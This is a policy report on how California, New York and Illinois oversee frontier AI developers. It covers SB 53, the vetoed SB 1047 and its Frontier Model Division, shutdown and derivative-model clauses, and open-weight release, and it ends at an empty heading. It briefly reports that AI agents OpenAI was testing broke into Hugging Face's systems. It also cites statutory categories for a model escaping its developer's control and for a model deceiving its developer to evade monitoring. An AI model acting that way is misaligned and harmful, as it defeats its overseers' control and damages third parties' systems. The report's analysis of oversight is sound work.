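# State agencies for frontier AI oversight, and the tension between open development and safety

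## What is a state body for frontier AI, and why does openness complicate its work?

A state body for frontier AI is a public office that oversees the companies developing the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Some of these offices are new. New York is placing one inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Others are older agencies with an added job. California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, also receives reports of serious AI incidents. "State" here mainly means a US state. Other government bodies do related work and are useful for comparison, including the European AI Office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US federal center that tests models by agreement with their developers.

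US states began regulating frontier AI before Congress did. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, lists California, New York and the European Union as regulators of frontier model development, and the US federal government as a non-regulator. The state laws target rare and very large harms. California's main statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must result from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries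 out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Many people who accept the need for such laws also want AI to be widely available, and not only through a few large companies. One way to spread it is open release, in which a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, run and change. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter in favor of open release in the summer of 2026. But open release removes most of the tools a safety agency would use in an emergency.

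### Frontier models and training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can then support many applications. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a legal search tool may all run on the same foundation model. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time.

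That definition shifts with every new release, which makes it hard to put in a statute. A company needs to know whether a law applies before it starts an expensive training run, and an agency needs some way to check. Legislators have therefore settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to improve its predictions. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, and compute is the total. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is different from the operations per second that engineers use to measure a chip's speed.

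California and New York both set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years at full speed to do that many, and 20,000 such chips would need 58 days. Later training also counts, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on its first training run and another 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning (further training on new data) has exceeded the threshold.

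*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces the American threshold of 10^26 operations to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order is no longer in force, but U.S. state law still uses the threshold. The European Union applies its heaviest obligations from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European AI Office can also designate smaller models that it judges risky.

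A second threshold defines a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Both states include affiliates' revenue (for New York, see the State Senate's bill text), so a small laboratory owned by a rich company can still count as large. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but only large ones must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. An independent start-up that trained a model of this size on investors' money, before it had much revenue, would have only the lighter duties. California's legislature wrote in its findings that it wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that new legislation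 may then be necessary.

Compute is a rough proxy for frontier capability, so a threshold can exclude very capable models or include ones behind the leading edge. Bommasani and colleagues named eight examples of frontier models as of March 2025. Only one of them, xAI's Grok-3, is among the three models above 10^26 operations that CSIS listed in 2026 from estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Part of the mismatch is probably due to missing data, since developers seldom publish their compute, but part of it is real, because more efficient methods can produce a very capable model well below the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom made this objection when he vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. Sexton cites an Epoch AI projection of 239 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, at which point the threshold would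 include many models behind the leading edge.

The choice of proxy particularly affects oversight of open models. Three of the eight models that Bommasani and colleagues named (Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3) were free to download, and none of them is on the CSIS list. A state could build an effective oversight office that had no authority over some of the strongest open models of the day. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and they advise lawmakers to provide a way to revise the numbers or replace the metric. California has partly done so. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first set due by January 1, 2027, but the legislature still has to act on them.

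### How developers release a model

Slater points out that openness is a matter of degree. A developer chooses how much of a model to release, and the more it releases, the more control it loses.

The most closed choice is internal use, where the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and only its staff and software use the model. This gives the developer the most control it will ever have over the model, but not perfect control. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

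Hosted access, which can be free or paid, comes next. The weights stay on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Because every request passes through the developer's systems, the developer can log and filter requests, close accounts and replace the model overnight. It can also choose its customers. Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models in the spring of 2026 so that selected organizations could repair security flaws before attackers had the same tools.

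In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's knowledge and fine-tune it to change its behavior, including by training away its refusals to help with dangerous requests. The license may forbid certain uses, but enforcing it requires finding the violator and suing them.

People often call any downloadable model "open source," but the term properly means more. Slater describes traditional open-source development as giving users reliable permission to use, study, modify and redistribute software. An open-weight model can fall short if its license bars some users or purposes. Stricter definitions of open-source AI also require the training code and information about the training data, because nobody can tell from the weights alone how the developer made the model. For a regulator, technical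 control ends when the weights become available for download. Full open source also gives up most of the legal control, but it lets outsiders check more of the developer's claims about the model.

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ..." A developer must therefore publish a transparency report whether it sells access through an API or uploads the weights to a public site.

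### One flaw in two models

Suppose that a month after a model's release, a researcher finds a style of question that gets the model to give expert-level help with a biological weapon, despite its safety training.

If the model is hosted, the developer can block that style of question the same day. It can search its logs for other people who asked, suspend their accounts and tell the police. It can also retrain the model, or switch it off if retraining fails. An agency that wants any of this done faster needs to contact only one company, and any change the company makes takes effect for every user at once.

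If the weights are public, the developer can take down its download page, publish a corrected version and issue a warning. But people who already have the old version can keep it, and those who want the dangerous answers have a strong reason to do so. The developer has no logs to search, because the requests never reached it. An agency could order the developer to stop distributing the model. It could perhaps also order cloud companies to stop running it for customers, which would affect many users because the largest models need expensive servers. Copies on private machines and in other countries would keep working.

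This permanence is also much of what users value in open software. A business that builds on a downloaded model knows that the supplier cannot withdraw it, and it can keep sensitive data on its own computers. A state that wants developers to offer that assurance can't also have a reliable way to recall models. Slater concludes that legal duties should depend on what each party knows and controls, and that lawmakers should not broadly require developers to police all downstream use. That seems fair to developers, but it leaves the agency responsible for risks created by users it may be unable to identify.

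The contrast is less stark than the example suggests. A developer may fail to notice misuse of a hosted model, and thieves may copy weights the developer meant to keep private. How much the loss of control matters also depends on marginal risk, the extra danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

### What a public body might be asked to do

Legislatures can hand out powers over AI developers separately, and mostly they have. Seven kinds of duty appear in the state laws and proposals:

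- Collect information. An agency receives incident reports and risk assessments from developers, and may pass them on to other officials.
- Give guidance. It advises companies on good practice, or advises lawmakers on the law, as California's Department of Technology must do on the definitions in SB 53.
- Set standards. It writes binding rules. New York's office can require additional reports by regulation. California's governor proposed going much further on November 18, 2026: under the plan in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
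- Certify auditors. It decides who is competent to examine a model on someone else's behalf. California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to draw up criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), meaning auditors that the agency designates for their expertise in assessing AI risk. No developer has to hire one, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The same agency must open a wider register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, under the law summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).
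- Enforce. It investigates violations and seeks penalties, a job that California and New York give mainly to their attorneys general.
- Order emergency action. It tells a developer to restrict or shut down a model. CSIS found no such power in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York, but the November proposal would give it to California.
- Promote development. It supplies money, computing power or expertise so that more people can build AI. SB 53 provides for a group within the Government Operations Agency to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power, once the legislature funds the work.

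Most of these duties apply to an open-weight developer much as they do to any other until it publishes the model's weights. After that, it is likely to report fewer incidents because it no longer sees how people use the model, and an emergency order affects only the copies still controlled by someone within the state's reach.

### Who holds what in December 2026

California has spread its duties over four offices, while New York has concentrated more of them in one. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described in mid-2026 as recently approved, requires developers to undergo evaluation by an outside party, which the other two states left optional.

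| State | Who holds what |
|---|---|
| California | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the Department of Technology advises on definitions, the Attorney General enforces, and the Government Operations Agency will designate auditors. |
| New York | From January 1, 2027, an office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports and writes rules, and the Attorney General enforces. |
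| Illinois | Under SB 315, outside evaluators must assess frontier developers, and developers must report serious incidents to the authorities. |

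## What was California's proposed Frontier Model Division meant to do?

The Frontier Model Division would have been a California state office that collected safety certifications from the developers of the largest AI models, advised the state on AI emergencies, and appointed a committee on open-source AI. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco proposed it on February 7, 2024, in Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). In August, the legislature cut the Division from the bill but kept the Board of Frontier Models that was to supervise it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

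SB 1047 changed so much in those seven months that many claims about what it "would have done" are true of only some versions. Wiener's original bill was titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024). By June 5 the title had become the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The July 3 text and the final text kept that title. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28, and the Senate passed it on August 29.

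### The Division's duties

The February bill placed the Division in the Department of Technology, which approves and oversees the state government's own computing projects. Developers would have started dealing with the Division before training a model. Anyone planning a model above 10^26 operations, or one likely to match such a model on standard tests, first had to decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination." This required reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, or come close to one, even after other people modified it. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

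A developer that could make the determination had to certify it to the Division under penalty of perjury. One that could not had to protect the model against theft, send the Division a written safety protocol, build a way to shut the model down, and file a certification every year, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The February text gave the Division these duties:

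- Review the annual certifications and publish summaries of the findings.
- Publish developers' incident reports in anonymized form.
- Issue guidance, standards and best practices, and accredit outside parties, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed them.
- Advise the Attorney General on possible violations.
- Describe which AI events would probably amount to a state of emergency and what the governor could order in response, and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim one.
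- Run confidential forums where developers could share safety practices without breaking antitrust law.
- Advise the legislature on AI bills when asked, and monitor both safety risks and the market for AI models.
- Draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom a hazardous capability had injured.
- Charge fees, including one for each certification, up to the reasonable cost of running the office.
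- Appoint and consult an advisory committee for open-source AI.

The Division could not fine a developer or stop a model. The Attorney General had to sue, and a court could then order a shutdown or the deletion of the weights. In an emergency, the governor would act under existing powers, which the Division's guidance could not limit. The fees gave the Division little independence, because they went into a fund that it could spend only if the legislature appropriated the money.

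At first the Division's main influence was its guidance. In the February and June texts, a developer without a safety determination had to "implement all covered guidance," which included whatever the Division issued. The Division had no formal power to make rules, but its guidance could have worked much like them. The July text only required developers to "consider" the guidance, but it gave the Division formal rulemaking power. By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, the Division had to issue regulations resetting the compute thresholds that determined which models the law covered.

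### The advisory committee for open-source AI

The bill defined an open-source model as one that is "made freely available" and that people may freely modify and redistribute. The definition did not mention training code or data, so it would have included many models released only as weights.

The committee would issue guidelines that open-source developers could use to evaluate models without hazardous capabilities. It would also advise on incentives, including tax credits, for developers of open-source models that the law did not cover, and advise the Division on future policies and legislation affecting open-source development. By July, the advice on incentives went to the legislature instead of the Division, which made sense because the Division could not grant tax credits.

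The February, June and July texts all left the Division to appoint the committee's members and decide their number, qualifications and terms. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the committee as an advisory council "to advocate for and support" safe open-source AI, but the bill did not require it to advocate for anything or give it its own budget.

Under the limits on the first two tasks, a university group releasing a small model could have received testing guidelines and perhaps, one day, a tax credit, but a company planning to publish the weights of a frontier model would have received neither. Openness and safety are hardest to reconcile in that second kind of release, which the committee could have addressed only through its third task, advising on future policy. The evaluation guidelines were also somewhat circular, because they were for developers of models without dangerous capabilities,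 but a developer often needs to evaluate a model to find out whether it has any.

### From a Division to a Board

The Board of Frontier Models was added to the bill in June, two months before the Division was removed. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis of the bill, the committee's amendments would let the Division both decide which companies the law covered and influence how strictly they had to comply. The committee wanted a more public and accountable body to oversee an office with that much discretion. It moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under the five-member board. The governor would appoint three members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry and one from academia. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one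 each.

The August amendments removed the Division from the bill and split its work between the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency. Developers would send their incident reports and compliance statements to the Attorney General, and the statements would no longer be made under penalty of perjury. The Agency would update the compute thresholds, write rules for auditors and issue safety guidance, all of which needed the Board's approval. This was the Board's main remaining power. The rules for auditors were stronger than the Division's guidance, which had not been mandatory, according to the campaign's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final bill also moved the first annual audits from 2028 to 2026, a year before the deadline for the rules that auditors were to follow.

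The final text did not reassign several of the division's duties. It dropped the emergency guidance, the emergency committee, the published summaries of incidents, the jury instructions and the fees. It also dropped the open-source committee and the bill's definition of an open-source model.

From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, argued that Wiener had renamed the Division as the Board and eliminated it "in name only." The bill's history does not support this claim, because the July text includes both bodies. But the newsletter had a point, since the power to redraw the thresholds survived under a board of political appointees.

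The final Board had nine members. The governor would appoint five, again with Senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members of its own choosing. The open-source community kept its seat, but its share of the Board fell from a fifth to a ninth.

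New conflict-of-interest rules would also have narrowed who could fill the seat. Members could not hold a financial interest in a company the Board regulated or take instructions from anyone outside the Board. An engineer with shares in Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, would have been ineligible if Meta trained a covered model. The seat would more likely have gone to an academic, a volunteer or someone from a smaller company, who would have served as an independent member rather than a delegate. Whoever appointed a member could also dismiss them at will, which would have limited that independence.

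### The shutdown clause

Open developers objected most to two clauses. The first required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown." The February text defined this as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models," on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person." "A person" could mean only the developer or anyone at all. If it meant anyone, a developer could not lawfully publish a model's weights without first making a safety determination, because it could not stop other people's copies. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that supporters of open source worried that only closed models could comply.

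The June 5 text narrowed the shutdown duty in two ways. It limited the duty to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster, and it exempted models that people had obtained under a license "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. If anyone could accept the license without asking, the developer did not need to be able to shut down the copies. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the exemption hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient."

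Later that month the Assembly committee replaced the exemption with a simpler test of control. A full shutdown now meant stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, and any derivatives "controlled by a developer." The committee explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model rather than into the model itself. It wrote that open-source users could "rest easy" that their downloads would contain no permanent kill switch. The August text removed the remaining doubt by applying the control limit to the covered model as well. It also required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

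Cloud operators could still have shut down some downloaded copies. The proposal required them to be able to cut off the computing resources of any customer using enough to train a covered model, whoever had developed the customer's models. A large company running a modified open model could have lost its computing power, but someone running the same model on a few rented chips could not.

These amendments largely settled the dispute over shutdown by narrowing the requirement so much that a shutdown would no longer have been effective. Under the final bill, a developer that discovered a lethal flaw in an open-weight model would have had to stop only its own copies.

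### Responsibility for derivative models

The second clause concerned what other people make from a model after its release. The February version required the original developer to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent anyone from causing critical harm with the model or a derivative of it. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A derivative was any copy, modified or not, so the original developer's duties still applied even if another company downloaded the model and spent more on retraining it than the original developer had spent on building it.

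The amendments tried to set a point at which responsibility passed to whoever modified a model. They also narrowed the law's coverage with a cost threshold.

| Version | Models covered | When a fine-tuned copy became the modifier's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Above 10^26 operations, or similar in performance | Never |
| June 5 | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Above 25 percent of the original model's training compute |
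| July 3 | Same as June | At 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August (final) | Same as June | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

Under the June rule, modifiers needed a figure that only the original developer had to know whether they had passed 25 percent, so the bill had to require developers to share enough information for them to tell. With a fixed number, modifiers could count their own operations. A fixed number also shifted responsibility sooner for very large models. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the 25 percent rule set the threshold at 2.5 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning, more than eight times the fixed number set in July.

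The Assembly committee identified a more serious problem with all these thresholds, which is that very little further training may make a model dangerous. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. It also cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The first figure is 65 million times the second. A person could remove a model's safeguards while staying far below any threshold in the bill, and the original developer would still be responsible for the result. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. It left the threshold in place and relied on the Division to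 correct it later.

The final bill softened the duty in other ways. It required developers to "take reasonable care," where the July text had required safety protocols that provided "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which roughly matches the idea of marginal risk. It also covered only harm that the developer had caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. But the bill voided any contract term, including one in a license, that shifted liability for a violation onto users.

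The August wording may also have left a gap. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $500 was neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. This was probably a mistake, since the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modification, but it affected the cheap changes that worried the committee.

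Open developers got most of what they wanted on shutdown requirements but less on derivative models. A company still had to judge how others might modify a frontier model before publishing its weights.

### The case for the bill and the case against it

Supporters argued that the bill required little of a few very rich companies. The Assembly committee estimated in June that a covered model would need about ten times as much compute as any existing model, and said the requirements broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. It called basic risk assessment "the bare minimum." Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, also said that no public model yet met the definition. Senator Scott Wiener called the bill "light touch" in his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

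Senator Scott Wiener argued that a law was needed even if companies already did these things, because they could abandon a promise when it became expensive. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public." Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a former AI lead at Google, wanted "legislation with real teeth" and thought the bill sensibly balanced AI's promise against its risks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another co-sponsor, said the bill would also help academics and start-ups compete.

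The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, wrote that "liability should rest with the user who intended to do harm," because a developer cannot foresee or block every use of its model. It wanted the state to regulate high-risk applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, warned that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses." The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, feared that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The version it was criticizing exempted derivative models from most duties, so a start-up would face less regulation if it built on a large company's model than if it trained its own.

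Some of these objections led to changes. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not get an exemption from the bill's main duties without testing a model they had not yet trained. The Assembly committee agreed that this was confusing and removed the exemption. It also extended the duties to derivatives, which partly addressed the Chamber of Progress's complaint. The $100 million threshold protected most start-ups in any case.

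The argument over liability is harder to settle. The Chamber's principle works poorly for open weights, because the user may be untraceable and a lawsuit is unlikely to deter someone who sets out to cause mass casualties. The developer is then the only party the law can influence in advance. But if a hundred training examples can undo a model's safeguards, a developer that interprets its duties strictly may conclude that it should not publish weights at all. The bill left the courts to define "reasonable care", so developers could not know beforehand which releases were safe from legal challenge.

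### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate approved the final version 29 to 9. OpenAI was among the bill's Silicon Valley opponents (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' argument but objected to the bill's method. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that a California-only law might be warranted if Congress did not act. But he wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out the smaller, specialized models that worried him. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model,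 regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill for doing both too little and too much. The two complaints are compatible if the objection is to regulating by size, which can miss a dangerous small model and burden a harmless use of a large one. But the bill's history slightly weakens the complaint that it did too little. The February text also covered models that cost less to train but performed as well as the largest ones. The legislature removed that provision in June, when it added the $100 million threshold. The state could later adjust the compute thresholds by regulation, but only a new law could lower the cost threshold, so regulators could not have extended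 the bill to efficient models. Even the February version would have left out most narrow, specialized models, the kind Newsom mentioned.

Newsom's veto message mentions the Board once, without criticizing the Board, in a description of the bill. It does not mention open source. The veto is therefore not evidence that Newsom rejected a frontier AI office or sided with open developers. On the same day, he announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). That effort led to the 2025 expert report and then to SB 53.

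### Openness and safety in one office

Neither body ever opened, so SB 1047 shows how lawmakers design such an office but not how one performs. The original design applied the two mandates to different models, so an official would seldom have had to promote and police the same release. The Division would have encouraged open-source projects that were too small or too harmless for the law to cover, and applied the same safety duties to every covered model, open or closed.

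The July amendments weakened that separation. The office that took advice on helping open-source developers would also decide each year how much compute made a model subject to regulation. Lowering that threshold could turn projects that qualified for encouragement into projects the office had to police, so its own open-source committee would have had reason to resist. The problem was limited because the Division could never regulate a newly trained model that had cost less than $100 million in computing power.

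The open-source committee did little to win over open developers. It was in the bill from the start, but they still opposed the bill because they objected to its definitions of "full shutdown" and "derivative model." When the legislature rewrote those definitions, even the Chamber of Commerce acknowledged "important steps" toward the open-source community, though it remained opposed. A state would probably reassure open developers more by writing duties they can meet than by offering them a place on a committee.

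When the Division was abolished, other offices took over its core safety work, but none took over the guidelines and incentives for open-source AI. The bill still required the Government Operations Agency to consider the open-source community's views when writing regulations, and still gave that community one of the Board's nine seats. But it set no criteria for the Board's approval of those regulations, so the weight given to openness would have depended largely on whom the governor appointed.

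## What duties do the existing state bodies hold, and how have they worked?

California, New York and Illinois have similar frontier AI laws. Developers must publicly describe their safety practices and report serious incidents to a state agency, and the state's attorney general can sue large developers that break their own published rules. California's law has applied since January 2026. The other two take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California has a record to examine.

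All three laws follow the "trust but verify" ethos on which Bommasani and colleagues based their principles in the expert report California published in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. Because AI changes so quickly, lawmakers risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. Companies also hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say.

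The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets detailed rules for how large frontier developers manage their own risks. Each developer must publish a framework that addresses ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also summarize its risk assessments in a transparency report for each new model it releases. The bill's provisions for state oversight are less detailed and depend on three offices.

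### Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services (OES). SB 53 counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
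- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three kinds require actual harm, so a developer whose model weights were stolen would have nothing to report under them until someone was hurt. Only the fourth kind can give the state a warning before any harm occurs, and it has several conditions.

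A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police rather than OES. The reporting form covers the date, why the event qualifies as an incident, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may, but need not, amend its report. Members of the public can also file reports. OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

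Large developers also send OES summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, with no public transparency report during that time. Developers send the summaries every three months by default, but they can choose another "reasonable schedule" by telling OES in writing. Only OES staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries.

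OES can forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From January 1, 2027, it must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized totals. If a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, OES can let developers follow that rule instead. SB 53 gives OES no power to demand more documents, question a developer's engineers or order a repair.

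### Advice on definitions, and penalties

California's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them, whether the test for coverage is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider federal and international thresholds and hear from academics, industry, government and the open-source community.

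These aims conflict. A developer can apply a compute threshold before training starts, but outsiders can rarely verify the result. A test of what a model can do would track the frontier more closely, but a developer could not run it until the model existed.

Under SB 53, the Department can recommend changes to the three definitions that determine which companies must report. The law does not require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident," which determines what those companies must report and turned out to be the weaker part of the law.

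The Attorney General enforces SB 53 by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue, since the category starts at $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

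Employees are another source of information for the Attorney General. SB 53 protects workers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer these workers an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law defines an incident slightly more broadly for these protections than for employers' reports, and includes a theft of model weights that damages property. The protections can therefore cover an engineer responsible for managing the risk of such a theft, even if the employer would not have to report it.

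### New York's office in the Department of Financial Services

New York copied most of California's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports but gave more of the work to a single office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and the amendment that finalized it on March 27, 2026. The new office, in the Department of Financial Services, will receive incident reports within 72 hours and summaries of internal-use risk every three months, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

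The office will also keep a register, much as a financial supervisor does. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement with its business names, the address of its main office and its addresses in New York. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has owned that much in the past five years. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership changes. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. For more serious violations, the state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

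Unlike OES, New York's office can also write regulations that require additional reports or publications, including information about what happened after an incident. It could probably require reports of near misses without new legislation, although a developer might argue in court that such a rule went beyond the statute. From January 2028 the office must publish anonymized incident data for the governor and legislature each year, and it can recommend changes to any part of the Act, including the definition of an incident, which California's Department of Technology has no duty to review.

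### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois, like California, assigns the administrative work to its emergency managers. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) runs the program in consultation with the state's Attorney General, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers send IEMA-OHS summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to both IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Attorney General, who can sue, therefore learns of an incident at the same time as IEMA-OHS, which responds to it, whereas California's Attorney General has to rely on OES to pass a report along.

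Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). IEMA-OHS must work with the Attorney General to set up a way for the public to report incidents, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

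Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit within 30 days, and the Attorney General and IEMA-OHS receive the results.

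An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's backers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. Using the auditors that the state will designate under SB 813 remains optional.

A compliance audit is narrower than a safety test because the auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. A company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

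### One incident under two sets of deadlines

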